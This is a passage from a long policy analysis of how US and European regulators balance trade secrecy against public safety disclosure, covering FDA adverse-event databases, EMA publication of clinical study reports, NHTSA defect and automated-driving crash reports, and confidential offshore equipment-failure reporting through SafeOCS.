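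A company can't lawfully respond to this publicity by sending fewer reports, and the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its maker fails to report. The reports also reveal little know-how, because an account of what a drug did to a patient seldom shows how to make the drug.

### One event in two databases

Suppose a patient is recovering from surgery, and a pump is feeding a new painkiller into his vein. His heart stops. The staff revive him, but he has to stay in hospital for another week. A nurse thinks the pump ran too fast, while a doctor suspects the drug, whose label does not mention heart problems. The event then reaches the public like this:

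1. The doctor tells the drug's maker. Under 21 CFR 314.80, which appears in eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. "Unexpected" means that the drug's current label does not list it.
2. The hospital has 10 working days to tell the pump's maker. If the patient had died, it would also have had to tell the FDA.
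3. The pump's maker has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). It has only five working days if it learns that the pumps need urgent action to protect the public from substantial harm.
4. Both companies investigate and send the FDA anything important that they learn later.
5. The FDA publishes the drug report in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) and the pump report in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database (MAUDE).

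The drug report gives the patient's age, sex and weight, the dose, the lot number and any other medicines he was taking. It also records whether the problem went away when he stopped taking the drug and whether it came back when he took it again. The pump report gives the model and lot number. If the manufacturer got the pump back and examined it, the report summarises the findings. If not, the manufacturer has to explain why. MAUDE includes a written account of the event, but the public version of FAERS does not, so readers have to request it.

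| | Drugs | Devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the maker reports | Any adverse event, whether or not the maker thinks the drug caused it | Deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to, and dangerous malfunctions |
| Deadline | 15 days if serious and unexpected; otherwise every quarter for three years after approval, then every year | 30 days, or five working days in urgent cases |
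| Personal details that the FDA withholds | Names of patients, health professionals and hospitals, and locations | Patients' details, serial numbers of implants, and the identity of the hospital |

The device rule also covers near misses. If a pump runs too fast but a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer must still report the malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Airlines, by contrast, depend on pilots to volunteer accounts of their near misses. Mandatory reporting can work for devices partly because a malfunction, meaning a failure to perform as intended, is easier to define than a pilot's poor decision.

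### What the FDA removes

The FDA's general disclosure rules, also in the eCFR, determine what the agency removes from a report before releasing it. Section 20.61 defines a trade secret much as the D.C. Circuit did in its 1983 decision on lens implants, so the secret must relate directly to production. It also protects valuable business information that a company customarily keeps in strict confidence. Section 20.63 protects the privacy of patients and people who volunteer reports, but it does not let a company cite privacy to remove its own name or its product's name.

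A company can mark records as confidential when it submits them, but eCFR's *Submission of records marked as confidential* says the marking does not bind the FDA. If someone requests marked records that the FDA may have to release, the company normally has 10 working days to object, and another five to go to court if the FDA rejects the objection.

The manufacturer's examination is the part of the pump report most likely to contain a secret. If it traced the fault to the software that calculates the flow, the FDA could delete the description of the software and still publish the fact that this model can deliver a drug too fast. In MAUDE, the code "(b)(4)", which refers to Exemption 4, often marks such deletions. The published part tells another hospital enough to stop using the model, but it might not help a rival manufacturer find the same flaw in its own software.

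Both reporting rules state that a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused the harm, and that the company may deny that it did. This partly removes one reason not to report. An injured patient's lawyer can still search MAUDE for similar cases, and the rules don't restrict how readers use the published reports.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The invented patient's heart may have stopped because of the drug, the pump, the surgery or an illness he already had. His two reports don't show which, and manufacturers often can't tell either. According to *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, MAUDE received 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, and manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of them. A reader who adds up the reports in both databases would also count the patient twice.

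Even if every report identified the cause correctly, the number of reports would not show how dangerous a product was. The table compares two painkillers, again with invented numbers.

| | Painkiller A | Painkiller B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports of cardiac arrest | 300 | 60 |
| Patients who took the drug | 3,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports per 10,000 patients | 1 | 3 |
| Share of cases that anyone reported | 10% | 50% |
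| Actual cases | 3,000 | 120 |
| Actual cases per 10,000 patients | 10 | 6 |

Painkiller A has five times as many reports of cardiac arrest as painkiller B, but B has three times as many per patient. The per-patient comparison is also misleading, because doctors report half of B's cases, since B is new and has been in the news, and only a tenth of A's. The actual rate is higher for A, at 10 cases per 10,000 patients compared with 6 for B. Some of these patients would have had a cardiac arrest without either drug. If that is true of 5 in every 10,000 patients, A causes 5 extra cases per 10,000 and B causes 1.

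FAERS and MAUDE are therefore better for noticing a possible problem than for measuring it. The FDA can measure problems somewhat better than the public can because, under eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports*, drug makers tell it every year how much of each drug they distributed and, where possible, how many patients took it. Outsiders usually can't see these figures. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) generally keeps production, sales and distribution data for biological products such as vaccines from the public, and the rule for other drugs is similar.

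So the FDA can leave the account of a patient's injury intact but use the commercial exemption to withhold how many patients took the drug, which readers need to know to interpret the account. The FDA could publish a range instead, as US workplace rules now require for secret ingredients. If it announced that between 100,000 and 300,000 patients had taken painkiller B, readers could work out that there were 2 to 6 reports per 10,000 patients from the total of 60. Rivals would learn roughly how well the drug was selling, but they can often buy similar estimates from market research firms.

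### Six million reports outside the public database

The device rule lets the FDA exempt a manufacturer from filing individual reports. From the late 1990s, the FDA used this power to run a program called alternative summary reporting, in which manufacturers summarised certain events every quarter. According to MD+DI (2019), the FDA described these events as "well-known and well-established" risks. This was a reasonable way to save work, because a reviewer learns very little from the thousandth report of a familiar fault. But the summaries went into a separate database that the public could not see.

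KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm* says its reporters requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA estimated a wait of up to 22 months and declined to speed up the request because it saw no "compelling need". The reporters then published stories showing that the hidden database contained more than a million reports, and on June 21, 2019, the FDA put the data online. MedTech Dive put the total at more than six million reports and the number of exemptions over the program's life at 108. The FDA revoked the last 13, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes, according to Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. 24 June 2019. Jeff Shuren* (2019). The head of the FDA's device center said the agency had been winding the program down since 2017, according to RRY Publications' *FDA Digs Up Hidden Adverse Event Data*. The press coverage may therefore have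 done more to get the old reports released than to end the program.

The released data concerned several kinds of product:

- **Blood glucose meters** accounted for 2.4 million of the reports, by the count in Legal Examiner's *FDA reveals over 6 million previously hidden medical device adverse event reports*, a law blog.
- **Breast implants** had been the subject of thousands of summary reports of apparent injuries. After further disclosures by the FDA, the number rose to more than 350,000, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*.
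- **Surgical staplers** had 84 publicly reported injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while manufacturers sent nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions to the hidden database.
- **Deaths** appeared in 176 reports, according to Medical Xpress (2019). About two-thirds involved certain heart valves, which the program allowed. The rest, roughly 60, should not have been there, and they involved products such as pacemakers, a ventilator and an insulin pump.

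Millions of people use glucose meters every day, so even a small failure rate would produce a huge number of reports, which makes the total of six million less alarming. The figures for staplers are more worrying. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have concluded that staplers rarely failed, because she had no way of knowing that more than 99% of the reports were held elsewhere.

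Trade secrets had little to do with these exemptions. The FDA justified them by saying the risks were familiar. They may have been familiar to its own reviewers, but doctors and patients could not see the numbers. The exemptions kept far more from the public than redacting the same reports would have. The program's replacement still saves much of the same work by letting manufacturers summarise malfunctions every quarter, but the summaries go into MAUDE, the FDA's public database.

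### Reports that arrive late

A duty to report within 30 days is also less useful if companies miss the deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, BMJ, 2025) examined manufacturers' first reports of events to MAUDE between September 2019 and December 2022. The sample contained 13,587 reports of deaths, 1,552,268 of injuries and 2,866,693 of malfunctions (Physician's Weekly, 2025), so nearly two-thirds were about malfunctions.

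Manufacturers filed 13.6% of the reports late, or about 600,000 (Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*). They filed 9.1% of the reports more than 180 days after learning of the event (HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025)). The late share of about 3 in 10 given in some coverage is probably too high, because it includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time (Schneider (2025), *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). However, the study could not count events that manufacturers never reported.

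Three manufacturers filed about half of the late reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025). This is encouraging because the FDA could fix much of the problem by pressing a few companies. Those three may not be the least punctual, however, since companies that file the most reports tend to file the most late ones.

Many of the late reports concerned infusion pumps and continuous glucose monitors (HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects*). If the maker of the hypothetical pump had waited six months to report, other hospitals might have kept using the same model. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial, published with the study, that argued for active surveillance using data from routine care. Investigators would search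 medical records for patients who used a device and see what happened to them, instead of waiting for a report. The records also include patients who came to no harm, which would help fill in the missing number of users.

### Europe's publication of clinical study reports

Adverse-event reports mostly concern products already on sale. Most of the evidence from before a product goes on sale is in clinical study reports, in which companies describe the design, methods and results of their trials, often over thousands of pages. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) kept all the data in a drug application from the public until the FDA approved the drug. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, took a more open approach. *Europe’s drug regulator wins court backing for data transparency policy* (Dyer, 2020) traces this approach to 2010,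 when the agency stopped presuming that the documents behind a successful application were confidential, a change that drug companies resisted.

Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, the EMA publishes clinical study reports once the decision on a medicine is final or the company withdraws its application. The company first sends a copy with its proposed redactions. For each redaction of commercial information, it must explain in writing why the passage is not already public and how publication would damage the company's legitimate economic interests. The EMA then accepts or rejects each redaction. Readers must agree not to use the reports to seek approval for their own products.

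The policy's first year of publication, which began in October 2016, covered about 50 medicines and 1.3 million pages. The EMA accepted about a quarter of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, and only 0.01% of the pages contained commercial redactions. That figure excludes details that companies changed or removed because they could identify patients. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam, and started to restore it in 2023.

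People can also request documents from the EMA under the EU's general access law. The two cases that the EU's highest court decided on January 22, 2020, began with such requests. In one, an unnamed drug company wanted a clinical study report that PTC Therapeutics had submitted, according to cep's *Third party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*. The other concerned toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine from MSD Animal Health Innovation and Intervet. The EMA decided to release the reports with some redactions, and the companies sued, claiming that the law should presume each report entirely confidential.

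The companies lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a summary of the judgments, gives these reasons:

- The EMA may presume that a category of documents is confidential, but it does not have to. It can examine each document instead, as it did here.
- A company that wants secrecy must identify the passages and explain how releasing them would concretely harm its commercial interests. A general claim that somebody might misuse the data is not enough.
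- The company has to give this explanation before the EMA decides. Witness statements that the companies produced afterwards did not count.

The European Medicines Agency took the rulings to confirm that transparency must be the rule and exceptions narrow. But the court held only that these companies had not shown which parts of their study reports were commercial secrets, and it did not rule out that such reports can contain them. US law sometimes differs little in practice, since the FDA won *Seife v. FDA* with the kind of specific explanation that these companies failed to give.

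### Whether trial designs help rivals

Drug companies argue that a rival can learn how to run a trial from a clinical study report. The report shows which patients the company chose, which doses it tried and how it measured improvement. The rival could copy the choices that worked and avoid the ones that failed, perhaps saving years of work. The request for PTC's report came from another drug company, so companies have some reason to worry.

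Researchers reply that outsiders need the full reports to find out whether a drug is safe and works. The best-known example is the flu drug Tamiflu. Most of the trials behind an influential claim that it prevented complications had never appeared in full in a journal. The manufacturer released the study reports in 2013, after a long campaign by independent reviewers. The reviewers then found that the evidence on complications was much weaker than the claim had suggested and that the drug increased nausea and vomiting. Researchers also point out that public registers and journal articles already describe much of a trial's design. Patents protect a new drug even when rivals can read about its trials, as does data exclusivity, a period in which makers of generic copies cannot rely on the original company's data.

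The researchers' argument is stronger for whole reports. If a company published a trial's results but kept its design secret, readers could not judge the results. A trial may find few side effects because the drug is safe or because the doctors did not look very hard for them. The industry's argument fits particular passages better, such as a new laboratory method or a plan for a future trial, and Policy 0070 lets companies redact those if they can justify it.

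The tiny share of redacted pages suggests that companies find few such passages. It isn't conclusive, because the EMA rejected most of the redactions companies proposed, and its standard may be too strict. Companies' continued applications for approval in Europe aren't good evidence that publication does them no harm, because they need approval to sell new medicines there.

The FDA has recently become somewhat more open. In July 2025 it published about 200 complete response letters, in which it tells a company why it will not approve a drug in its current form. It first redacted trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Most of the letters were about products it later approved. In September 2025 it added 89 letters about products it had not approved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. In August 2025 it began updating the public FAERS data daily instead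 of quarterly, although this does not make companies send their reports any sooner.

The letters about unapproved drugs probably matter most to other companies, because companies are least likely to read about these failures elsewhere. These letters contain the kind of warning that Public Citizen had hoped to get from the records of abandoned drugs in its 1999 case.

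## Car makers and the confidentiality of defect and crash reports

US car makers, like drug makers, have to tell a federal regulator when people blame their products for deaths and injuries. The FDA publishes most of the reports it receives after deleting the secrets in each one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides by category what to release from car makers' quarterly reports. It generally releases the categories that record deaths, injuries and property damage, but withholds most of those that might reveal a defect before anyone is hurt. For crashes involving automated driving, NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for a few fields of each report.

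### What makers report each quarter

In 2000 it emerged that Firestone tires on Ford Explorers had been failing, and many people had died before NHTSA opened an investigation. Until then, manufacturers that had not declared a defect had to send the agency little more than service bulletins and similar notices. NHTSA acknowledged in *Confidential Business Information* (2007) that it had not received enough information to identify the problem. Congress responded in November 2000 with the TREAD Act, which required NHTSA to collect information that could reveal defects earlier.

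Under NHTSA's early-warning rule of 2002, about 500 companies file detailed reports every quarter. They include makers of child seats, most tire makers, and companies that make at least 500 vehicles of a given type a year. Car makers break down their figures by model, model year and 18 systems, such as steering and airbags, and count fires and rollovers separately. An appendix to 49 CFR Part 512, the agency's rule on confidential information, determines which figures stay secret.

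| Category | What the company sends | Can the public see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths and injuries | Details of each incident in a claim or notice | Yes, except the end of the vehicle identification number |
| Property damage | Number of claims | Yes |
| Production | Number made, by model | Yes for cars and other light vehicles; no for trucks, buses, motorcycles, trailers, child seats and tires |
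| Consumer complaints | Number received | No |
| Warranty claims | Number paid | No |
| Field reports | Number of problems reported by staff, dealers and fleets, with copies of some reports | No |

A company can still ask NHTSA to keep a particular death, injury or damage report confidential. Tire makers must also tell NHTSA which tires they build to the same internal specifications but sell under different names. NHTSA keeps this list confidential, so a driver who hears that another brand's tire has failed may not know that her own tire is the same inside.

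NHTSA's binding rule keeps some categories of data confidential, so companies don't have to request confidentiality for them. The agency estimated that companies would otherwise file about 2,000 individual requests a year, on top of the roughly 450 it already received. Because it withholds information while a request is pending, a backlog would also have delayed the release of other records. These are good reasons to decide by category, but not to choose secrecy, since a binding rule making complaint counts public would have saved as much work.

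### Public Citizen and the tire makers in court

NHTSA first adopted most of these categories in 2003, and Public Citizen sued the following year. The Rubber Manufacturers Association, which represented tire makers, joined the case to argue for much more secrecy. The TREAD Act limits disclosures that NHTSA makes "pursuant to section 30167(b)" of the vehicle safety law. According to the appeals court's opinion (Garland 2008), the association claimed that this limit also covered requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Under that reading, the public could have lost access even to reports of deaths.

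In March 2006 the trial court struck down NHTSA's categories because the agency had not warned the public that it was considering them, according to Public Citizen's *Court Strikes Down Transportation Department Rule* (2006). But the court accepted that NHTSA could classify whole categories as confidential if it followed the proper procedure. In July it rejected the tire makers' claim, which had led the government to withhold the data on deaths, injuries and property damage. Public Citizen announced that the government now had to release the data. Modern Tire Dealer's *District court rules against tiremakers* reports that a spokesman for the tire makers said an appeal would challenge the court's reading of the Act.

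The tire makers appealed, and lost in July 2008. The court held that the plain language of the Act creates no blanket exemption for early-warning data, according to FindLaw's *Pub. Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Mfrs. Ass'n* (2008). By then NHTSA had repeated its rulemaking with proper notice and adopted much the same categories of confidential data as before. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, asked the agency to rescind them, according to NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2008), but they remain in Part 512. NHTSA justified them under the harm test that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2019, so it could probably defend them more easily today.

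### What a count of repairs tells a rival

Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars of one model and pays for 2,000 brake repairs under warranty. A rival that knows both figures, and that such a repair costs about $300, can work out that the repairs cost the company $600,000, or $6 a car. If the rival is thinking of buying the same brakes, it can demand a lower price or choose another supplier. Safety researchers would also want the number of repairs, because a high number may be the first sign that the brakes are failing. But the company can't publish that number without letting rivals estimate its warranty costs.

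Car makers gave NHTSA several versions of this argument. General Motors called warranty counts an index of a manufacturer's costs and said it did not give even its own suppliers full access to them. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, said independent makers of replacement parts would learn which original parts wear out and could aim their marketing at owners whose warranties were about to expire. Truck makers gave the example of a company choosing a lighting assembly. If a rival already used the assembly, the company could look up the rival's warranty claims, complaints and field reports, and learn in a day what the rival had taken years to find out.

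In the dispute over complaints, Public Citizen replied that bare totals were too basic to reveal a company's operations or plans. That is hard to accept when the totals cover every model and 18 systems over about ten model years. Nissan explained that a rival needs only to see where complaints are rising, because it can then buy the car, take it apart and find the reason. Public Citizen had a better point about production figures. Car production figures were already public, and it saw no evidence that this had harmed car makers. NHTSA answered that secrecy might still have benefited them, since a company planning its first hybrid would have liked to know how well Toyota's and Honda's early models sold.

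But the disclosures that the companies called harmful would often be good for drivers. If the rival in the example avoids unreliable brakes, its customers are safer. NHTSA could not count that in favour of disclosure, because the D.C. Circuit had ruled in 1999, in the case about abandoned drugs, that the public benefit of a particular disclosure does not affect whether Exemption 4 applies.

NHTSA also argued that the public would get little or no safety benefit from the complaint counts. Most complaints had nothing to do with safety, and a count alone cannot identify a defect. This is in tension with its view that rivals could use the same counts to choose between components. The two claims are compatible if manufacturers alone have the engineers to investigate a suspicious count. But university laboratories and consumer magazines also have engineers, who could at least have told NHTSA which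 components to investigate.

A second argument for keeping complaint counts confidential was that a company could make it harder to complain if it wanted its published figures to look better, and NHTSA cannot make companies collect information they don't already have. Public Citizen thought this unlikely because complaints are so valuable to manufacturers. It is probably right that no company would stop listening to its customers, but a company could still cut call-centre staff or close an online form. The argument is weaker for warranty claims, since a company can hardly pay for a repair without recording it. However, NHTSA also counts free repairs made after the warranty has expired, and a company could offer fewer of those.

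Manufacturers also warned that buyers would make unfair comparisons. A company with a longer warranty pays more claims, even if its cars are just as reliable. But NHTSA could publish the length of each warranty beside the number of claims.

The secrecy matters most before an investigation begins. Once NHTSA opens one, it generally releases complaint counts for the models and problem under investigation, and it publishes the complaints that drivers send directly to the agency. Until then, almost no one but NHTSA can compare companies' figures. From 2004 to 2006, makers of light vehicles reported nearly 163 million warranty claims, 9.5 million complaints and 5.8 million field reports. An agency searching that much data can easily miss a pattern, as NHTSA did with General Motors' faulty ignition switches.

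### Crash reports on automated driving

In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes individually. The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, which drive without human supervision, and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash can qualify if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that had qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, so the public now learns less about systems like Tesla's even when a company doesn't claim confidentiality.

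NHTSA publishes most of each report, including the company, model, city, road conditions, injuries and speed before the crash. A company may claim confidentiality for three things:

- the version of the driving system;
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions that the company designed the system for;
- the narrative, a written account of what happened.

In reports published up to 2025, Tesla generally claimed confidentiality for all three, while Waymo generally let NHTSA publish its narratives. A reader could therefore learn that a Waymo car was waiting at a red light when another driver hit it from behind. For a Tesla, the reader might learn the car's speed and which part was damaged, but not who did what.

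Waymo's practice shows that a company can publish crash narratives and remain a leading competitor, but publishing might hurt other companies more. Waymo has a reason to publish when its narratives show that other drivers caused many of the crashes. Tesla's reports have mostly involved customers driving their own cars, and a full account might show that the driver was inattentive, that the system failed, or both. Such findings give a company reason to worry about lawsuits and its reputation, which is a different concern from losing know-how to a rival.

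The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the information that Tesla had withheld. In June 2025, Tesla asked the court to keep it secret, arguing that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. The version number itself is hardly a secret, because Tesla owners can read it on the car's screen. But outsiders don't know how many crashes happened with each version. Rivals could use those totals to follow Tesla's progress, and drivers could use them to decide how far to trust the latest update. The totals could mislead both groups, however, if they don't know the distance driven on each version.

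The argument is weaker for the other two fields. A yes-or-no answer about operating conditions reveals little about how the system works. The narrative might contain technical details, but NHTSA could delete them and publish the rest, as the FDA does with reports on medical devices.

### Why engineers think crash data contain know-how

In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who work with crash data, from 12 organisations, about why their companies don't share more of it. The interviewees included engineers, researchers and managers at traditional car makers and specialised driving companies. The interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes each, and the team grouped the answers into themes.

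All of them saw the benefits of sharing. One complained that the test cars of different companies kept driving around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Nor did they think privacy was the main obstacle, since most already blurred the faces of passers-by. They were more concerned that a rival could learn four things from a company's crash data:

1. **How the company defines danger.** No standard definition exists, so the events that a company chooses to record show what it has learned to look for. One interviewee's team searched for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a serious collision.
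2. **How it builds its system.** The format and labels of the data give clues about the sensors and the machine-learning models, including prototypes that the company has not released.
3. **Where the system fails.** One interviewee had gone through the images that a model got wrong, worked out why, added similar images to the training data and tested the model again.
4. **Who might be liable.** Recordings may show that a driver was using a phone or breaking the law.

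The interviewees also stressed how much work it takes to find a few dangerous moments in a huge amount of ordinary driving. One company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Another interviewee called the data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to sell it.

The study is good evidence of how some engineers think, but weaker evidence of what companies would lose by sharing data. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, and note that the sample may favour people willing to discuss company practices and represents a Western viewpoint. The fear that rivals would profit from such data is largely untested because companies rarely share it, and one interviewee suspected that every company merely hoped its own data contained the secret.

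The fourth concern, the risk of a lawsuit, is also unrelated to know-how. A company may have good reasons to fear being sued, but a recording of a driver looking at his phone does not show a rival how to build a better car.

### Splitting a crash record field by field

The other three concerns can be tested on a hypothetical crash. At dusk, a driverless car hits a cyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road.

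| Part of the record | What others could learn about safety | What a rival could learn about design | Can the company separate them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place, light, speed and injuries | When and how badly the car failed | Very little | It has little to hide |
| Software version | Whether an update introduced the fault | How fast the system is improving | Only by hiding the version |
| Operating conditions | Whether the car should have been there at all | Limits that the company may already advertise | It has little to hide |
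| Narrative | What the car and the cyclist did | Perhaps how the software reacted | Usually, by deleting technical details |
| Sensor recordings | Exactly what the car could see | The quality and position of its sensors | Partly, by rebuilding the scene in a simulator |
| Diagnosis and labels | Why the car did not stop | How the company finds and fixes faults | Often not |

Most of the fields that NHTSA collects are in the first four rows, where the two kinds of information can be separated fairly well. The interviewees were mainly talking about the last two rows. Their concerns are therefore a much stronger reason to keep recordings and labels confidential than to withhold a short narrative.

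The diagnosis is the hardest part to separate into safety information and trade secrets. Suppose the company finds that its software missed the cyclist because nearly all the people in its training images were standing up. Other companies need that warning, but they would also learn from it which images to add. The company could keep its images and software secret and share only the scene, a person lying in the road at dusk. Even this would reveal something valuable, since several interviewees thought finding the right problem could take longer than solving it. The chemical company whose warning about a valve would reveal its solvent has a similar problem.

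A field that is harmless to release in one report may also reveal confidential information when a thousand reports are combined. If a company released every crash and near-crash record it had chosen to save, a rival could work out how it defines danger. NHTSA made a similar point when it released complaint counts for single investigations but refused to release the whole collection. Safety researchers need large collections, though, because one crash seldom shows a trend. NHTSA can reduce this problem by deciding which crashes every company must report, because the selection then reveals NHTSA's definition of danger rather than the company's.

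Sandhaus and colleagues suggest ways for companies to share lessons without handing over their recordings. Companies could contribute dangerous scenes to a common simulator and test their cars on all of them. They could also use federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model, each using its own data without sharing it. Universities could act as intermediaries for limited sets of data if they were allowed to publish enough for others to check.

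The simulator seems the most promising for crashes like this one, because every company could test whether its car stops for a person lying in the road without learning how the others solved the problem. But a company that contributed a new scene would still lose its head start, and its rivals could use the simulator without contributing anything. A rule requiring every company to submit a simulated version of each serious crash would deal with the free riders. Each company would lose the head start from its own failures but learn from everyone else's, although the most experienced company might still give more than it got.

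## Offshore oil and gas and reporting under statistical confidentiality

US offshore oil companies report failed safety equipment to a statistics office that has no power over them, whereas car makers send their defect figures to NHTSA, which can order a recall. For several years, the offshore regulator did not receive its own copies of the reports. The statistics office knows which company and rig each report concerns, but it may use the reports only for statistics, and an employee who deliberately reveals a source commits a crime. This arrangement, called statistical confidentiality, protects companies better than a regulator's promise of discretion, because a regulator that never receives a name can't publish it or punish anyone. But the regulator may then learn that a part keeps failing without learning where.

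### The Deepwater Horizon and the proposed safety institute

On April 20, 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, failed, and oil leaked for nearly three months.

Four months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a similar near miss happened in the North Sea on another rig owned by Transocean. Transocean wrote up the lessons, but they did not reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the national Oil Spill Commission's January 2011 report, cites a survey taken a few weeks before the explosion in which 46% of crew members thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

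The commission proposed an industry safety institute modelled on INPO, the nuclear industry's peer evaluator. The institute's staff and experts on loan from oil companies would audit each company's safety practices and share what they learned, while protecting proprietary information. The commission thought oil companies had the same motive as nuclear operators, because one bad company could ruin the whole industry's reputation. The government also had more leverage over oil companies than over nuclear plants, because it manages the oil under federal waters for the public and could make joining the institute a condition of drilling.

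But the commission also saw reasons why INPO might be hard to copy. The oil industry was more fragmented, with both global companies and small independents. Executives would want assurances that working together on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. Companies might also worry about disclosing proprietary information to competitors, because drilling technology seemed to vary more than reactor technology. Michael Bromwich, then head of the offshore regulator, warned that companies might resist inspections that could reveal "technical and proprietary and confidential information" to one another.

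Fragmentation was probably not decisive, because the nuclear industry had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island. The concern about technology is more serious. Rex Tillerson, ExxonMobil's chief executive, told the commission that "safety is not proprietary", but he also stressed that his industry kept moving to new places and introducing new technology. A company can tell its rivals that a cement seal failed without revealing much. But if an engineer on loan from a rival spends two weeks on a rig, she may see how the company drills in a type of rock that her own employer also wants to explore.

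The commission insisted that the institute be independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbied for the industry and also wrote many of its safety standards. Industry representatives had told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, API objected that one accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry and said it was developing its own safety program for deepwater drilling. API created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011.

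The Center collects safety data and lessons from its members, publishes them without company names, and accredits the firms that audit companies' safety management. This is part of what the commission wanted, but the Center belongs to the organisation that the commission considered unsuitable. The government also did not make membership a condition of drilling, so the Center has less power over a careless company than INPO has over a badly run nuclear plant.

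### How SafeOCS keeps names from the regulator

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) has regulated offshore safety since 2011. In August 2013 it agreed with the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) to develop a confidential system for reporting near misses, according to BSEE's fact sheet. The system is called SafeOCS, after the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal waters. BSEE sponsors it, but BTS, which is part of a different department, runs it independently.

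BTS collects the reports under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002. The Act lets an agency promise to use information only for statistical purposes, which means describing groups without identifying their members. The agency may not use the information to regulate or penalise the company that supplied it, or disclose the company's identity for those purposes without the company's consent. An official who wilfully breaks the promise faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The penalties also cover outsiders whom the agency appoints as its agents. This matters because SafeOCS uses experts from the oil industry, who might otherwise pass one company's secrets to another.

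A regulator's promise of confidentiality is easier to overturn than a statutory one. The NRC had to defend its promise to INPO in court for eight years. SafeOCS reports are exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests, and Maritime Reporter (2018) describes reports collected under CIPSEA as immune from legal process. An injured worker's lawyer therefore can't get the report from BTS, but can still ask the company for other records, such as maintenance logs.

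MarineLink's *Maritime Accidents & Confidential near-miss Reporting* compares BTS's role to NASA's in aviation. But NASA publishes individual reports after removing the names, whereas BTS publishes only combined figures. BTS also knows where each report came from, so it can count failures per rig and check for duplicates, which is harder with an anonymous collection like the chemical industry's incident database.

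### What companies report

SafeOCS began in May 2015 by accepting voluntary near-miss reports from companies and their employees, according to a SafeOCS presentation. Occupational Health & Safety's *BSEE Chief Says Most-Serious Offshore Incidents Declining* (2015) reported that BSEE's director urged "the entire offshore community" to take part. The voluntary part of the program, now called Industry Safety Data, also covers events that caused harm. SafeOCS staff were still encouraging more companies to join it in 2024, which suggests many had not.

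Companies must report equipment failures, however. BSEE's 2016 well control rule required them to report failures of blowout preventers and related equipment, and from October 2016 they could send these reports to SafeOCS. In November 2016, BSEE also began requiring them to use SafeOCS to report failures of pollution-prevention equipment, such as the valves that shut off a producing well.

In 2017, the first full year of reports on well control equipment, companies reported 1,129 component failures, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. The reports came from 18 of the 25 active well operators in the Gulf and covered 45 of its 59 rigs. Leaks were the most common type of failure, and one event spilled drilling fluid, according to Petroleum News' *Blowout preventer safety report from BSEE*. For 2019, the Bureau of Transportation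 Statistics (2024) counted 994 failures, 16.9% fewer than in 2018.

Few of these failures were near disasters. BTS counts any condition that stops equipment from meeting its specification as a failure, and crews found 84.7% of the 2019 failures during maintenance, inspection and testing. *SafeOCS, False Root Causes, and Blowout Repeats* (Clark, 2026), an article on the website of a company that sells accident-investigation training, gives a similar share of 81.9% for the year to July 2025.

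It is harder to tell why the other seven operators reported nothing in 2017. They may have had no failures, or they may have had some and not reported them. BTS could see which operators had filed nothing, but confidentiality makes it difficult for BSEE to find this out from SafeOCS, and so to enforce the duty to report.

### Acting on a pattern without a name

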